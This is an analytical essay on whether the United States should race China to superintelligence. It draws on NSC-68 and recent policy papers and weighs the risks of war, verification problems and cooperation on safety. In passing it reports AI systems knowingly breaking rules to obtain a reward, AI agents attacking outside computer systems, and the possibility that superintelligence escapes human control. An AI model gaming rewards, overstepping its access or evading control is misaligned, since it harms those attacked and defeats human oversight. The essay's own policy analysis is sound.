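On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but nobody outside its government has shown that it is racing to build superintelligence. NSC-68 based its judgment of Soviet aims on stronger evidence. Moscow had recently blockaded Berlin, and communists under its influence had taken over Czechoslovakia. Even so, in a passage that Drew reprints, NSC-68 described Soviet strategy as an expression of "traditional Russian caution" that sought the greatest results at the least risk. People who think China is racing infer its aims mostly from its form of government and its general ambition to lead, as Nitze inferred much about Stalin from communist doctrine.

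### What has changed since 1950

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become common in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended racing to AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that critics of the comparison object that AI is software, has uses throughout the economy, and is developed mostly by private companies. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima that convinced governments everywhere of the danger.

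Private control of AI matters to the comparison because NSC-68 went to a president who could decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Altman and Amodei to release a model. She thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But it misses how the harm occurs, because nobody ever released a nuclear weapon for anyone to use and improve. If a company holds the lead in AI, its country benefits only as far as the company and the law allow.

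AI's civilian uses weaken the idea that one side's gain is the other's loss. A better Soviet bomb made Americans less safe, but a Chinese hospital that uses AI to find tumors does them no harm. However, the same chips can train a medical model or a military one, so a government that withholds them for security reasons also withholds them from the hospital. Unlike delaying bombs, delaying AI may also leave people without treatments it could have helped to find.

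The American and Chinese economies also depend on each other far more than the American and Soviet economies did. China needs foreign chips and American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, so each government can threaten to cut off supplies but would suffer if the other did the same. Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a dangerous exception. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

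The United States is ahead in AI, as it was in atomic bombs and economic output in 1950. But the Soviet Union already had a much larger army close to Western Europe, which was NSC-68's strongest argument for more troops. China has no comparable advantage within AI. Its closest equivalent is its ability to build power plants and factories quickly, which may matter a great deal later, when robots and drones have to be manufactured in large numbers. For now, an American who wants safety through strength needs to preserve a lead, which requires less haste than closing a gap.

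The largest difference is that advanced AI might not obey the country that built it. An atomic arsenal could provoke a war, but it could not choose its own targets. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine think the first country to build superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and power of the technology but expect humans to lose control of it. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power. The value of winning therefore depends heavily on whether humans can control the technology, a technical question that Nitze's group never had to ask about bombs.

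Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether superintelligence would escape human control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to obtain a reward. Neither proves that superintelligence would escape, but a strategy that doesn't account for the possibility omits the way both countries could lose.

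### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the rivalry might lead to war, or humans might lose control of what the winner built.

The danger of being overtaken is the least persuasive objection by itself, because supporters of a race can reply that a country that does not compete is more likely to fall behind. It is stronger when combined with the evidence about Chinese aims. If Beijing is not yet racing, American talk of a race may convince it that it must, which would help create the competitor the United States feared.

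War could start in several ways. Each government might hand more military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, to machines to keep up with the other. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating part of a nuclear launch, is a precedent. Governments might also misjudge who is stronger, since AI is hard to count. One might enter a crisis unaware that the other had penetrated its computer systems, so both would expect to win. A government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it.

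Rendall and colleagues have doubts about that last danger. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other's data centers. The first reason became weaker in September 2026, when Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks about "super intelligence" under that name. Officials who take the technology seriously are more likely to negotiate about it, but also more likely to panic if a rival seems close.

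A race could cause a loss of control by shortening the time for safety research and drawing people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes outside criticism harder. Even careful developers can fall into what Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". If nine out of ten laboratories judge a system unsafe to build but the tenth goes ahead, the most optimistic laboratory has decided for everyone, and its judgment is the one most likely to be mistaken.

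Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that developers could slow down and avoid this. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China stands by while the United States approaches superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable consequences, and it would have to care about safety once it had won. They doubt the Trump administration cares enough. The new task force and the agreement on talks make that last criticism somewhat weaker than it was in 2025, but neither commits the government to use any of its lead to slow down.

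Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether removing safety rules, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", would help one of them win. His examples include a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but never became law. He argues that the policy makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the added speed improves national security on balance. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

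Abiri's argument about security is the best of the three. If an American model helps someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, Americans may die whether or not their country leads in AI. His claim that good rules can speed up innovation has less support, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, where technology changes more slowly. His opponents can also use the evidence that leads disappear within months. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive once AI was improving itself, so someone who agrees with him could conclude that even short delays matter. Abiri's criticism applies much better to OpenAI's requests of 2025 than to Amodei's later position, which calls for both a lead and regulation.

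### The case that the contest is real

The fullest reply to these critics is *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It treats the competition for dominance in AI as "unavoidably already underway" and argues that no better alternative is feasible. On this view, two evenly matched powers that do not cooperate will each lower their standards to get ahead, so a wide American lead is safest.

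The worry about close races has some theoretical support. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner, which complicates the case for using a lead to improve safety.

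CNAS also considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and suggests that spreading American AI might do more good than a limited agreement with Beijing. That was easier to believe in April 2025, before OpenAI had to report that its own agents had attacked outside computer systems. Such incidents make it hard to treat an American lead as a safety measure in itself, though they do not show that China is safer, because American companies may disclose more than Chinese ones.

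Another reply is that a prudent rival prepares for what China could do, whatever its present aims, because a government can change its mind in a week and chip factories take years to build. Bohlen supported rearmament in the early 1950s for much the same reason, although he rejected Nitze's account of the Kremlin design. This is a good argument for keeping a lead, protecting secrets and watching Chinese data centers. It is a weaker argument for cutting safety work, because a country with time to spare does not need to rush.

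### Agreements with China

In the same study, CNAS rated the prospects for cooperation with China as negligible on surveillance and other uses of state power, low on warfare and genetic engineering, and "medium-low" on catastrophic risks. The agreements so far have mostly concerned catastrophic risks. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel also deal with accidents and dangers. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or provides for inspection.

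Scientists have gone further than governments. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI development. According to Amadori and colleagues, one was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

A binding limit would need verification. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that if inspectors concentrate on chips, which are physical and come from few factories, verification could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before. But Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Nitze's group faced a similar difficulty in 1950. They noted in chapter VIII of NSC-68, which Drew reprints, that a control system would give less warning than experts had expected in 1946, because the Soviets now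 knew how to make a bomb.

The two sides would also give up different things. The drafters expected the United States to give up many more bombs and plants than the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union would have to give up its secrecy. A limit on AI would likewise require the leader to give up more progress, and China might give up more secrecy under inspections. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, attribute the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan was meant to preserve American dominance. Amodei's entente would invite the same suspicion.

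Safety research is an easier area for rivals to cooperate in. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. But Hatz cites a study in which Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Some AI safety methods may be simple enough to publish, but others could reveal how a leading model works.

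### Restraints the imitators left out

The Special Competitive Studies Project presented NSC-68 as a model for the present. Nitze's group also put limits on its own strategy, but the AI versions of the argument mostly omit them.

NSC-68's drafters considered preventive war and rejected it. Eric Schmidt, who chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In Hatz's summary, it suggests that countries could deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence because each could attack the others' AI facilities. Bombing a data center to stop a rival's research would be preventive war by NSC-68's definition. Covert sabotage is harder to classify, and the drafters were willing to use covert operations. But a strategy that relies on attacks on AI facilities should at least address the drafters' objections to preventive war.

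Chapter IX of NSC-68 also says that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements. This described American policy at the time more than a principle, and NSC-68 did expect a hydrogen bomb to add pressure on the Soviet Union. The settlement Aschenbrenner proposes, by contrast, works only if China knows that it has lost the race.

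NSC-68 called for a negotiating plan "developed and agreed with our allies", above all Britain and France, and its sixth chapter counted the alliance's reliance on persuasion and consent as a strength. Amodei's coalition of democracies keeps some of this role for allies. The White House's Action Plan, by contrast, asked allies to adopt American export controls and proposed tariffs and other penalties if they sold China what American companies could not.

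NSC-68 concluded, in the text Drew prints, that consultation with congressional leaders and "a full explanation of the facts" to the public were essential to the program's success. The government then kept the paper secret for 25 years. Today's authors publish their arguments, which is a clear improvement, but many of the facts a voter would need are known only inside the companies, including what their unreleased systems can do and how often those systems misbehave. Aschenbrenner's proposed government project would keep still more secret. Amodei's proposal to admit outside evaluators would help, provided they could report what they found.

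NSC-68 also held that the United States would be better off in the long run if no country kept atomic weapons in its peacetime forces, although it called for more of them in the meantime. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to accept that nobody, including Americans, should build superintelligence until people know how to control it. Amodei's conditional support for a pause in December 2026 comes close, but the Action Plan contains nothing like it. Giving up powerful AI would be a greater loss than giving up bombs because of its civilian uses, so the comparison supports delay or limits better than abolition.

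In Chapter IV, the drafters expected a world of many nations whose conflicts would continue even after victory, and they warned that it could be "fatally dangerous" to forget that there are "no final solutions". Amodei's "eternal 1991" and Aschenbrenner's settlement after a decisive win would both be much more final. A rival that expects to live under such an arrangement forever has more reason to resist it than one that expects another chance.
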